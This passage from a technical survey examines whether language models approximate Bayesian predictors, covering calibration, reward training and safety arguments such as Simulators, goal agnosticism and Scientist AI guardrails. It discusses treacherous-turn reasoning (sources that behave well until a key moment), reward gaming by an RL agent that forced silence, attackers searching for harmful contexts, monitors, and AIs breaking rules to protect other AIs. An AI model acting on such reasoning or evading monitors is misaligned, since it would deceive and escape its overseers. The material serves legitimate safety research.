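Real training may not reach the optimum. Hubinger and colleagues note that in practice, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its start. They doubt that the convergence result holds for such early stopping. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that their theory does not explain the measured relationship between reward and distance from the starting model.

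### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making false statements partly because most tests penalize admissions of uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is the better strategy. If the test also deducted three points for each wrong answer, "I don't know" would be better whenever the chance of being right was below 75%. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to add such penalties, because new hallucination tests would leave the incentives of the dominant leaderboards unchanged.

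A model that guesses can still be calibrated, since it can give its guess a probability of 10%. Rewarding accuracy is a greater problem for the posterior-sampler idealization, because it encourages a model to always give its most probable answer. In the example where A has probability 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, a model that samples its answers is right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always answers A is right with probability 0.6. Optimizing for accuracy therefore favours a model whose output no longer shows its uncertainty.

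Some departure from the base model may still be desirable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that even an ideal predictive model will sometimes state falsehoods. Suppose the next words of a text give an obscure person's birthday. A predictor that has no information about that person assigns each date a probability of about 1 in 365. It is perfectly calibrated, but the date it samples is nearly always wrong. The paper suggests that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Training a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases moves it further from the distribution of human text but makes it more useful.

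### Confidence in the assistant's answers

Users often see only the confidence a model states, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured this. They gave each model a question with each of the four options in turn filled in as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one condition and in the user's turn in the other. They recorded the model's confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and as a phrase such as "somewhat high".

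The models were more confident in answers placed in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by percentages and 27 when measured by phrases. Calibration was also worse for these answers, with ECE higher by 0.10 to 0.26. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence higher by 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The position of the answer may not explain the whole effect, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

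Total confidence across the four options averaged about 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% in the user's turn. The total should be 100% when every option is judged on the same evidence, but each option appeared in a separate conversation, so the evidence differed. A predictor with no information about a question except that assistants are right 80% of the time would give 80% to whichever option the assistant states, for a total of 320%. This is coherent, but 80% is too high for this experiment, because the experimenters chose the answers and only one in four was right.

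In ordinary use the model writes the answer itself, so the answer adds no information about the question. A model that became more confident after writing it would repeat the mistake in the example by Ortega and colleagues, where a model treats its own choice of box as if an expert had made it. The higher confidence also appeared on GSM8K mathematics problems and other questions without listed options. On GSM8K, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08 to 0.14 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

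Placing a model's answer in the user's turn before asking for its confidence brings its stated confidence closer to how often it is correct, without further training. This doesn't change the distribution from which the model draws its answers.

### Adjusting confidence after training

The standard fix is temperature scaling, which flattens the model's probabilities using a single temperature fitted on questions with known answers. This worked fairly well for Kadavath and colleagues, but Jin and colleagues point out that a temperature fitted on one kind of question often fails on another.

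The optimum for reward training shows why. Suppose that on history questions the reward favours A by 1 and training raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.92, as before. On chemistry questions the rewards are equal, so the probability stays at 0.6. A temperature of about 5.9 brings A back to 0.6 on history questions but lowers it to 0.52 on chemistry questions, so no single temperature can correct both.

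Jin and colleagues change the model's weights instead. Their method fits the model to training questions while making its predictions on other questions as uncertain as possible. They tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had become overconfident through preference training, and report that it did especially well on unfamiliar kinds of question. Raising uncertainty too far would make a model underconfident, so the method relies on the fit to the training questions to limit the increase.

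Another approach adjusts the post-trained model's confidence using its pretrained version as a reference, without changing the weights (*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, 2026). Both this method and temperature scaling are meant to match confidence to observed frequencies, but neither trains the model to update on evidence.

### Rewards that score confidence

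Developers could also remove the incentive for overconfidence from the reward. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models tend to favour confident replies whether or not they are correct, so one option is to correct that bias in the reward model. A more direct option is to have the model state a confidence q with its answer and to subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

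If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. In the running example, answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while answering A with 0.92 earns only 0.26. Answering B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16, so the reward still favors the more probable answer.

The shape of the penalty affects whether a reward encourages calibration. If a model stating confidence q received a reward of q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one, its expected reward would be q × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is right. The best policy would be to claim 100% confidence whenever p was above one half.

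A Brier penalty rewards a model for stating confidence that matches how often it is right, but not for sampling its answers from the posterior. If the posterior gives answer A a 60% probability and answer B 40%, the best policy is to answer A every time and state 60% confidence, whereas a posterior sampler would answer B in 40% of its replies. This calculation covers only the questions used in training, and good calibration on other questions would depend on how the model generalizes.

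### Training on requested distributions

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to sample from probability distributions. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They call a model calibrated if its repeated answers follow the requested distribution. This differs from calibrated confidence, where answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

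One experiment compared two kinds of training. Hard-target training shows the model numbers drawn from the distribution and minimizes ordinary log loss. Soft-target training calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and trains the model to match it. Suppose the answer should be 12 with probability 0.6, 17 with probability 0.1 and 25 with probability 0.3, and each digit is one token. The first digit should then be 1 with probability 0.7, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 6/7. Soft targets contain more information per example, so training with them needed 189 steps, while training with hard targets used 1,988.

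The researchers fine-tuned 12 post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. Their main measure was the average distance between the sorted samples and where they should have fallen, relative to the width of the distribution. Both methods typically cut this error by a factor of two to four and performed equally well with the same number of training steps. This agrees with the loss argument for pretraining. The improvement also held when the wording changed. For the models tested, the worst of four rewordings after training gave better results than the best one before it.

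Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random city or animal, the trained models spread most of their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

This training comes closer than the other fixes to what ideal Bayesian prediction requires of the output, because it makes the model sample in proportion to given probabilities. It addresses failures like the one with 98 blue and 99 red marbles. But the prompt states the distribution, so the model never has to infer it from evidence, and Bayesian updating remains untested.

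### Bayesian teaching

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained models to update on evidence. In its task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight they wanted. After five rounds, the model should have learned how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and stops. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to calculate the exact posterior over them after each round.

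Without fine-tuning, most models hardly improved after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor using base models helped much. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on example conversations. In "oracle" teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, it recommended what the Bayesian Assistant would have, including its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where chance is 33%.

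| Model | Training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 |
| | Oracle | 50 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36 | 38 |
| | Oracle | 48 | 62 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 37 |
| | Oracle | 43 | 53 |
| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 |
| Bayesian Assistant | | 58 | 81 |

Training on the flight task also improved the models' performance on other tasks. On hotel recommendations, which they had not seen in training, Gemma's accuracy after the last round was 37% without fine-tuning, 53% with oracle teaching and 66% with Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, the corresponding accuracies were 54%, 61% and 73%. Qiu and colleagues report that with human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences, the models trained by Bayesian teaching outperformed the Bayesian Assistant,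 which assumed consistent choices.

Fine-tuning on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations works better than fine-tuning on the oracle's, even though only the oracle's are always correct. Early in a conversation, the text doesn't provide enough information to infer the user's choice. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 58%, 27% and 15%. Over many users, the oracle's examples contain all three flights in those proportions, while the Bayesian Assistant's examples always contain the most probable flight. With unlimited data, a model trained with log loss on the oracle's examples would learn the proportions, and its top choice would usually be just as good. The training set had only about 31,000 recommendations, so the Bayesian Assistant's less noisy examples probably taught the model more.

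The same argument implies that Bayesian teaching does not train models to be calibrated. A model that learned perfectly from it would assign nearly 100% probability to the recommended flight even when the user had only a 58% chance of wanting it. Its choices would reflect Bayesian updating, but its probabilities would be overconfident.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these trained models more closely, mainly Gemma. The version with Bayesian teaching matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle version. Both gave more probability to their chosen flight than the Bayesian Assistant did. The Bayesian version still tracked the Assistant's uncertainty better. The entropy of its probabilities had a correlation of 0.61 with the entropy of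 the Assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the oracle version.

Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either version's rate of agreement, although this average could hide changes in individual recommendations.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes to read the posterior over the user's preferences from the models' internal activity. After the final round, the divergence between the probed and exact posteriors was 0.35 for the Bayesian version and 0.45 for the oracle version. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers altered the internal activity to insert a chosen belief about the user. This shifted the Bayesian version's recommendations partway towards those the belief implied, although no single layer or token accounted for the effect. Copying the Bayesian version's internal beliefs into the oracle version raised the oracle version's agreement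 with the Bayesian Assistant, but not to the Bayesian version's level. The training therefore seems to have taught the Bayesian version both a more accurate posterior over preferences and a better way of turning it into a recommendation. That posterior covers only users' tastes in flights, a much smaller set of hypotheses than the possible sources of a text.

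## Safety arguments that treat the model as a posterior sampler

A model's prediction errors matter for safety only if a safety argument depends on its predictions. Several writers have argued that a system that only predicts would lack the motives that make a capable AI dangerous. Their arguments rely on different assumptions about the predictor, and some require much less than exact Bayesian inference.

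### Simulators and goal agnosticism

The essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022) calls a language model a simulator and anything it portrays, such as a smuggler planning a journey, a simulacrum. janus compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws move a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge. Similarly, a goal expressed in generated text belongs to the simulacrum, not the model. janus also claims that a good predictor can portray agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

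janus's essay describes the training objective as Bayes-optimal inference and text generation as repeated sampling from the posterior, but it bases its safety argument on a simpler fact about how the model is trained. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reason to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid shutdown. janus expects none of this from a model like GPT-3, because pretraining never samples the model's output and then scores what happens next.

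Generative adversarial networks are trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Such a network controls what it draws, so it can avoid difficult subjects. janus mentions one that always draws anime characters with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. A language model in pretraining can't avoid difficult predictions this way, because the training text determines which token it must predict.

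A note in the essay adds the qualification that attention lets predictions of later tokens use the network's internal computation at earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computation partly to improve those later predictions. But the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so training never rewards a prediction for changing what follows.

In the comments on *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka objected that predicting text can require abilities that no author had. To predict a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, a model has to factor each product, even though the author only had to multiply. Rohin Shah defended the essay as a good first approximation of what base models write, and did not read it as a claim about their internal mechanism. Habryka's example also applies to an ideal posterior sampler, which would put nearly all its probability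 on the correct factors and so could far exceed the abilities of the people whose text it learned from.

porby's *FAQ* defines a goal-agnostic system by two conditions. First, a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction. porby compares "negligible" to the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash. Second, no accurate description of the system can include unconditional preferences about the outside world. The system must be best described as an agent that maximizes expected utility, where the utility depends only on which output follows which input.

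A thought experiment in the *FAQ* shows why the second condition is not enough. A machine has a switch with two positions. In one it does nothing, and in the other it tries to cause as much harm as possible. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences about the world, but one of its two settings is disastrous. porby compares a language model's context to a switch with an illustrative 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which is harmful.

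porby expects prediction to produce goal-agnostic systems because the training data describe so many different agents. Consider a model that learns from games of both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. It predicts badly whenever the aims of one game leak into the other, so training ties each aim to its own context. A model that perfectly predicted a single person would face no such pressure, and porby does not count it as goal agnostic.

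The *FAQ* also argues that training works against a desire to predict well. Suppose the correct probabilities for the next word are 60% and 40%, and the model shifts them to 50% each to favour a word that would make later text easier to predict. This raises its expected loss by 0.02 nats and has no benefit during training, because the text continues as written. If training instead rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole passage that the model generated, the shift could improve its score.

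porby doesn't claim that predictive loss guarantees goal agnosticism. A network with enough internal space to simulate a whole world could develop goals there. porby gives a probability of about 70% that roughly goal-agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman abilities in a useful way.

### A predictor among other possibilities

Hubinger and colleagues treat the predictor as one hypothesis about what a large language model might be. Their other hypotheses include a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimizes its own loss, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They argue that if we know only that a model learned by predicting, we cannot safely use it for anything, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs. They still consider the predictor hypothesis plausible, partly because prediction is a simple objective.

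"Conditioning Predictive Models" describes a language model as a predictor that infers the hidden state of the world from observations. It compares the process that collects and filters web text to a camera, and a prompt to something the camera has seen. It also assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction at that point and never makes an early prediction worse to make later ones easier.

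Hubinger and colleagues worry less about how accurate the predictor is than about what it predicts. They think a human-level AI doing its best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be untrustworthy, even though its imitation would fall short. They propose asking the predictor for the most useful work that humans could produce, such as AI safety research.

### Building a predictor on purpose

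Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to design a non-agentic predictor instead of hoping that pretraining has already produced one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they trace much of the danger to training on rewards, because a capable enough agent could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever delivers it. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals and would approximate a Bayesian posterior.

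Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a separate agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the agent proposes installing a software patch, and Scientist AI would forecast the consequences. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail blocks an action if it is too likely to violate the safety rules under at least one plausible interpretation of them.

Suppose the limit is 1% and there are two interpretations. Under the first, which is 90% likely to be right, the action has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules. Under the second, which is 10% likely to be right, it has a 4% chance. The posterior average is 0.49%, which is below the limit, but the guardrail blocks the action because the 4% chance under the second interpretation is above it.

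Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probabilities of events, whereas a language model predicts what people would write. *AI Safety* suggests that training a model to continue human text could give it human drives. This might explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical requirement for training. It defines a set of transformations, called consequence shufflings, that turn a predictor Q into another predictor σQ. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

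J(Q) = J(σQ) for every shuffling σ

Such an objective cannot reward a predictor for the effects its outputs would have after deployment. Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, so the paper's bound on the probability of harm assumes that training does not make such predictors much more common than they were at the start.

### The argument step by step

None of these texts sets out the full argument in this form, but the reasoning about posterior samplers has four steps:

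1. The model's outputs follow the posterior predictive distribution over continuations.
2. The weight of each source depends on its prior probability and the evidence in the context, and not on what an output would cause.
3. The model therefore selects no output for its effects.
4. In ordinary contexts, dangerous sources have very little weight.

If all four hold, the model rarely produces dangerous text in ordinary use and does not steer towards it.

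The second step follows from Bayes' rule, because neither a source's prior nor the probability it gives the context depends on what happens after the output. An agent would instead compare possible outputs by the expected value of their results.

The third step establishes only that the model does not itself choose words for their effects. The source may have chosen its words that way, as a blackmailer does, and a model that continues the blackmailer's letter reproduces those choices.

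The writers rely on different parts of this argument:

| Argument | What the predictions must be like | What training must be like |
|---|---|---|
| *Simulators* | Bayes-optimal only as an ideal limit | It never scores the consequences of outputs |
| *FAQ* | Approximately Bayesian, with a negligible chance of dangerous behaviour | It scores each prediction separately, on very varied data |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Aimed at the right thing, though possibly inaccurate | It produces a myopic predictor that generalizes well |
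| Bengio and colleagues | Accurate enough to enforce a safety limit | It does not reward effects on the world |

In these arguments, the claim that the system has no goals of its own doesn't require exact Bayesian prediction. It depends on the training and on how the result generalizes. Accurate probabilities matter more for the fourth step and the guardrail, because both depend on the size of small risks.

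Reinforcement learning weakens all of these arguments because it scores the results of outputs. porby suspected that fine-tuning had moved GPT-4 and Claude 2 only slightly away from the ideal, but warned that heavy training on distant, sparse rewards could teach unpredictable instrumental behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the predictor view was the best one for models trained on human feedback.

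### Continuing a dangerous agent

Even a perfect posterior sampler would continue a dangerous agent's plan as faithfully as any other text. porby accepts that a strong predictor would cause a catastrophe if given a context that calls for catastrophic outputs, and argues that people should give it other contexts. On this view, the advantage of a goal-agnostic system is that someone has to push it towards harm, whereas a powerful optimizer with a badly specified goal tends towards harm by default.

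Users could provide the push by accident. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a powerful predictor for the output of an AI system, because it might portray a dangerous one. Yet users do this when they write a prompt that sets up a conversation with an AI assistant.

The fourth step is also weaker for deliberately chosen prompts. porby's definition concerns behaviour sampled at random, but an attacker can search for the rare contexts a random sample would miss. The *FAQ* calls misuse an extreme concern and says goal agnosticism does not prevent it.

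To guard against accidents, porby suggests independent monitors that stop the system when its outputs go wrong. These should work better on a predictor than on a hostile superintelligence, because the predictor has no motive to evade them. But an agent the model simulates could have such a motive, so this defence works best if the model rarely simulates agents of that kind.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

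When a forecast influences the event it describes, more than one forecast can be correct. For example, a bank's customers might all read a model's forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, they stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct once published, and Bayes' rule alone does not determine which one to publish. A forecaster that minimized its expected loss would publish 99%, even though this makes the bank far more likely to fail, because its expected loss would be 0.06 nats instead of 0.20.

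Pretraining does not create this incentive, because the training texts already exist. A model that samples from the training distribution only has to predict what some forecaster would write, and there is a single correct distribution for that. The difficulty arises when people use the output as a forecast, because reading it can change what happens.

porby replies that even short prompts usually contain enough information to constrain such predictions. Different contexts would also lead to different ones, so a model would need a consistent bias to seek out harmful outcomes. This makes deliberate steering less likely, but it does not settle which of the two forecasts the bank's customers would read.

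The effects of a model's outputs can also accumulate from one training run to the next. In an example from *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then become training text for a later model. If the later model discovers the same computation, training reinforces it. The weights still depend only on evidence within each run, but over several runs the model's prior comes to depend on what earlier outputs caused, even though no one rewarded those effects.

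### Sources that behave well until it matters

If two sources have made identical predictions so far, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weight at its prior value however much text the model sees, because each text multiplies both weights by the same likelihood. For example, a manipulative adviser might give the same advice as an honest one until a very important decision. If the prior gives manipulative sources substantial weight, a perfect posterior sampler will give manipulative advice correspondingly often when that decision comes. In the comments on *Simulators*, Shah cites concerns about a malign prior as his reason for seeing some chance of catastrophe from a far larger base model.

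The *FAQ* replies that language models do not sample programs from a universal prior, which gives weight to every possible program and favours short ones. It argues that their training distribution is very uneven and that powerful maximizers are unlikely to appear in it by default. This argument is reasonable for ordinary prompts, but an unusual prompt can raise the weight of an initially very improbable source.

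Hubinger and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a complete solution to the AI alignment problem, written today. Human researchers are very unlikely to have written one, so the model might infer that a malign superintelligence had tricked everyone. Suppose the prior probability of such an AI is one in a million, and it would produce the document with probability one in a hundred. If human researchers would produce it with probability one in a billion, the AI is ten times as likely as the humans to have written it.

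The model could also attribute the document to a world in which alignment research is more advanced. If that world has a prior probability of 1/1,000 and would produce the document with probability 1/1,000, the malign AI's posterior probability falls to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this possibility would limit how strange the inferred world is. They also propose training on text labelled with genuine dates and web addresses, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source.

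### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(human, imitator) small, and the penalty limits KL(agent, imitator), but neither limits KL(agent, human). If a human would never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, KL(human, imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then incurs no penalty, even though KL(agent, human) is infinite.

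Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computable predictors that gives an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For every program that imitates the humans, a slightly longer one does the same until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward. The two make identical predictions before that event, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the programs that switch keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An agent can then adopt the switched behaviour while diverging from the mixture by at most Δ bits in total.

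For 20 extra bits, this weight is about one in a million, and the total penalty over the agent's lifetime is 14 nats. More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but the agent can still wait for a simple event that has never happened before.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

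The agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once the silence was established, continuing it added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over these 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always produce behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that repeated silence is that common in real conversations of this kind, so the agent had probably exploited an error in Mixtral's predictions. They acknowledge that the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The result is still evidence that a small total divergence can allow a large change in behaviour.

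Their argument also limits how reassuring the Bayesian interpretation from Korbak and colleagues can be. In that interpretation, the optimum of reward training is a posterior with the starting model as its prior. If an action has prior odds of one in a million and a reward higher by 1 than the alternative, training with a penalty strength β of 0.05 multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and makes the action almost certain. The resulting posterior is dangerous if the reward was wrong.

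None of this is an argument against plain sampling from the imitator. A sampler would take a one-in-a-million action about once in a million tries, whereas an agent that optimizes a reward can seek that action out.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. If the true model of the humans is among the plausible ones, an agent's divergence from the humans is at most its divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

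The system would need to ask for help less often over time, but nobody yet knows a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximating it with several trained networks where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also departs from ideal Bayesian prediction by design. If three equally probable models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the posterior predictive probability is about 17%, but the pessimistic imitator assigns the action 0%.

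## How far the arguments survive approximation error

Every language model tested so far departs from ideal Bayesian prediction on some task. An error matters for the safety argument only if it undermines one of the argument's four premises, and the tests cover some premises much more than others.

| Premise | Relevant measurements | State of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs follow the posterior predictive distribution | Drift in long samples, order effects, too much weight on recent observations | False as an exact claim, with errors from about 0.01 to more than 2 nats |
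| The weights of sources ignore what an output would cause | None, because no test varied the consequences | Untested in base models, false after reward training |
| The model selects no output for its effects | None, for the same reason | Untested in base models, doubtful after reward training |
| Dangerous sources have little weight in ordinary contexts | Loss and calibration, which barely register improbable outputs | Plausible but unverified |

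Most of the evidence concerns how accurate the predictions are. Inaccuracy alone could still make a model dangerous if small errors add up, or if large errors occur where nobody measured them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a probability p of making a dangerous error at each step, given that it has not made one yet. The probability of at least one such error in m steps is

1 − (1 − p)^m

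If each step independently has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 steps is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million per step.

KL divergence adds up in a similar way. Let P be the ideal predictor's distribution over whole texts and Q the model's. The divergence between them is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over contexts drawn from P:

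KL(P, Q) = Σ over tokens of the average of KL(P(next | context), Q(next | context))

An error of 10⁻⁴ nats per token is less than a hundredth of Qwen2.5 7B's excess loss on coin flips. Over 10,000 tokens, the error adds up to 1 nat.

To see what 1 nat allows, sort all possible texts into those that contain some event and those that do not. Sorting can only lower the divergence. If the ideal predictor gives the event a probability of zero and the model gives it b, the divergence between the sorted distributions is −log(1 − b), so

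b ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P, Q))

For 1 nat, the limit is 63%. A model can reach it, for example, by having the same small chance of starting the event at every token.

### The direction that training controls

Pretraining lowers KL(P, Q), which only lightly penalizes a model for giving probability to something people never write. The opposite direction, KL(Q, P), would limit that probability much more strictly. The table shows the highest probability a model could give to an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the ideal predictor.

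| Total divergence (nats) | If it limits KL(ideal, model) | If it limits KL(model, ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 76% |

If an event had zero probability under the ideal predictor, it would also have zero probability under any model with finite KL(model, ideal). But calculating this divergence requires the ideal predictor's probabilities for text that the model wrote, and nobody has those.

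The direction of the KL divergence also determines which contexts it averages over. KL(ideal, model) averages over contexts that the ideal predictor would produce, so it places no limit on what a model writes after it has written something the ideal predictor never would.

Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes reward while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a base model. They prove that such an agent raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the base model perfectly imitates a trusted person. The limit is a poor safeguard in the cases that worry them, where maximizing the reward is harmful.

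### Errors in rare contexts

A total over many tokens still describes average behaviour, which can hide large errors in rare contexts. Suppose a model's expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by 1 nat in one context in a million. In that context, the model could give 63% probability to text to which the ideal predictor gives zero probability. This error adds only 10⁻⁶ nats to the model's average loss per token, and a test on a million tokens would have a 37% chance of including no such context.

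If the average divergence per token is ε, the divergence within a set of contexts with total probability w can be as high as ε / w. With ε at 0.01 nats and w at one in a million, the limit is 10,000 nats, which rules out nothing. To guarantee that the model assigns less than 1% probability to impossible outputs in those contexts, a developer would need to know that ε was below about 10⁻⁸ nats. Developers can't establish this for web text, because nobody knows the entropy of the text to anywhere near that precision.

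Counting failures directly doesn't give a much stronger guarantee. If a tester draws n random samples and none is dangerous, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so a trillion clean samples would give a limit of 3 × 10⁻¹². porby's *FAQ* sets a far stricter standard for goal agnosticism. Its benchmark for a "negligible" chance is the chance of guessing a text from its hash, which is about 10⁻⁷⁷ for a SHA-256 hash.

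porby allows that "negligible" is not a single number, but no test could confirm anything close to this one. Testing could show that a model fails the standard. Confidence that it passes has to come from an argument about what training produces, such as porby's argument that broad training data makes any particular kind of agent rare.

### Contexts that someone looks for

These figures assume that contexts come up by chance. Suppose a model writes something catastrophic 63% of the time in one context in a million. Across random contexts, the rate is about six in ten million. An attacker trying contexts at random would need about a million attempts to find a bad one, and an attacker who learned from failed attempts might need far fewer. After finding one, the attacker can reuse it and succeed 63% of the time.

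A developer can do the same thing without meaning to. Suppose they sample 1,000 replies to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. If a harmful kind of reply has a probability of one in 1,000 and scores best whenever it appears, the developer will keep one 63% of the time.

Reward training can also exploit rare behaviour. An agent trained by Cohen and colleagues, for example, learned to make a teacher say nothing. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total divergence budget lowered the average divergence per token, but it did not make the agent behave more normally. With a budget of 10 nats, its replies were empty about as often as in shorter conversations, and with 20 nats they were empty more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence.

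### Errors with and without direction

KL divergence measures the size of errors but not whether they favour a particular outcome. Suppose a model makes 10,000 choices between two options that should be equally likely, and each time it gives one of them a 51% probability. The total divergence is 2 nats. If the favoured option always promotes the same outcome, the model will choose the option that promotes it about 5,100 times instead of 5,000. If the outcome that the favoured option promotes varies at random, the expected excess is typically about one choice.

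Undirected errors mostly cancel out when harm requires many small pushes in the same direction. But sometimes a single error can be enough to cause harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database. In that case, only the probability of the error matters, whatever caused it.

The incoherence found in language models is not in itself a sign of a hidden goal. GPT-3, for example, prefers labels near the end of a prompt, which serves no recognizable purpose. But coherence doesn't rule out a hidden goal either, because an agent could predict accurately on every test and depart from its predictions only when an output mattered to its goal.

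Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess" theory, in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was questioning the assumption, made in many accounts of AI risk, that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. If he is right, AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than a planned takeover. He also argued that they would be less surprising, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a consistent agent with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

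His evidence was a survey of acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Five of them ranked 60 organisms, people, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six ranked the same list by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He noted that people may mistake a plan they don't understand for incoherence, and that a less coherent system can be more effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies consistently falls by half, it becomes five times as effective.

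### Measuring the hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on language models. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all released in 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They then split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Squared bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

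For example, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. A model that is always right on 60 of 100 questions and always wrong on the other 40 has an error of 0.4, all of it squared bias. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question also has an error of 0.4, but 0.16 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 60%.

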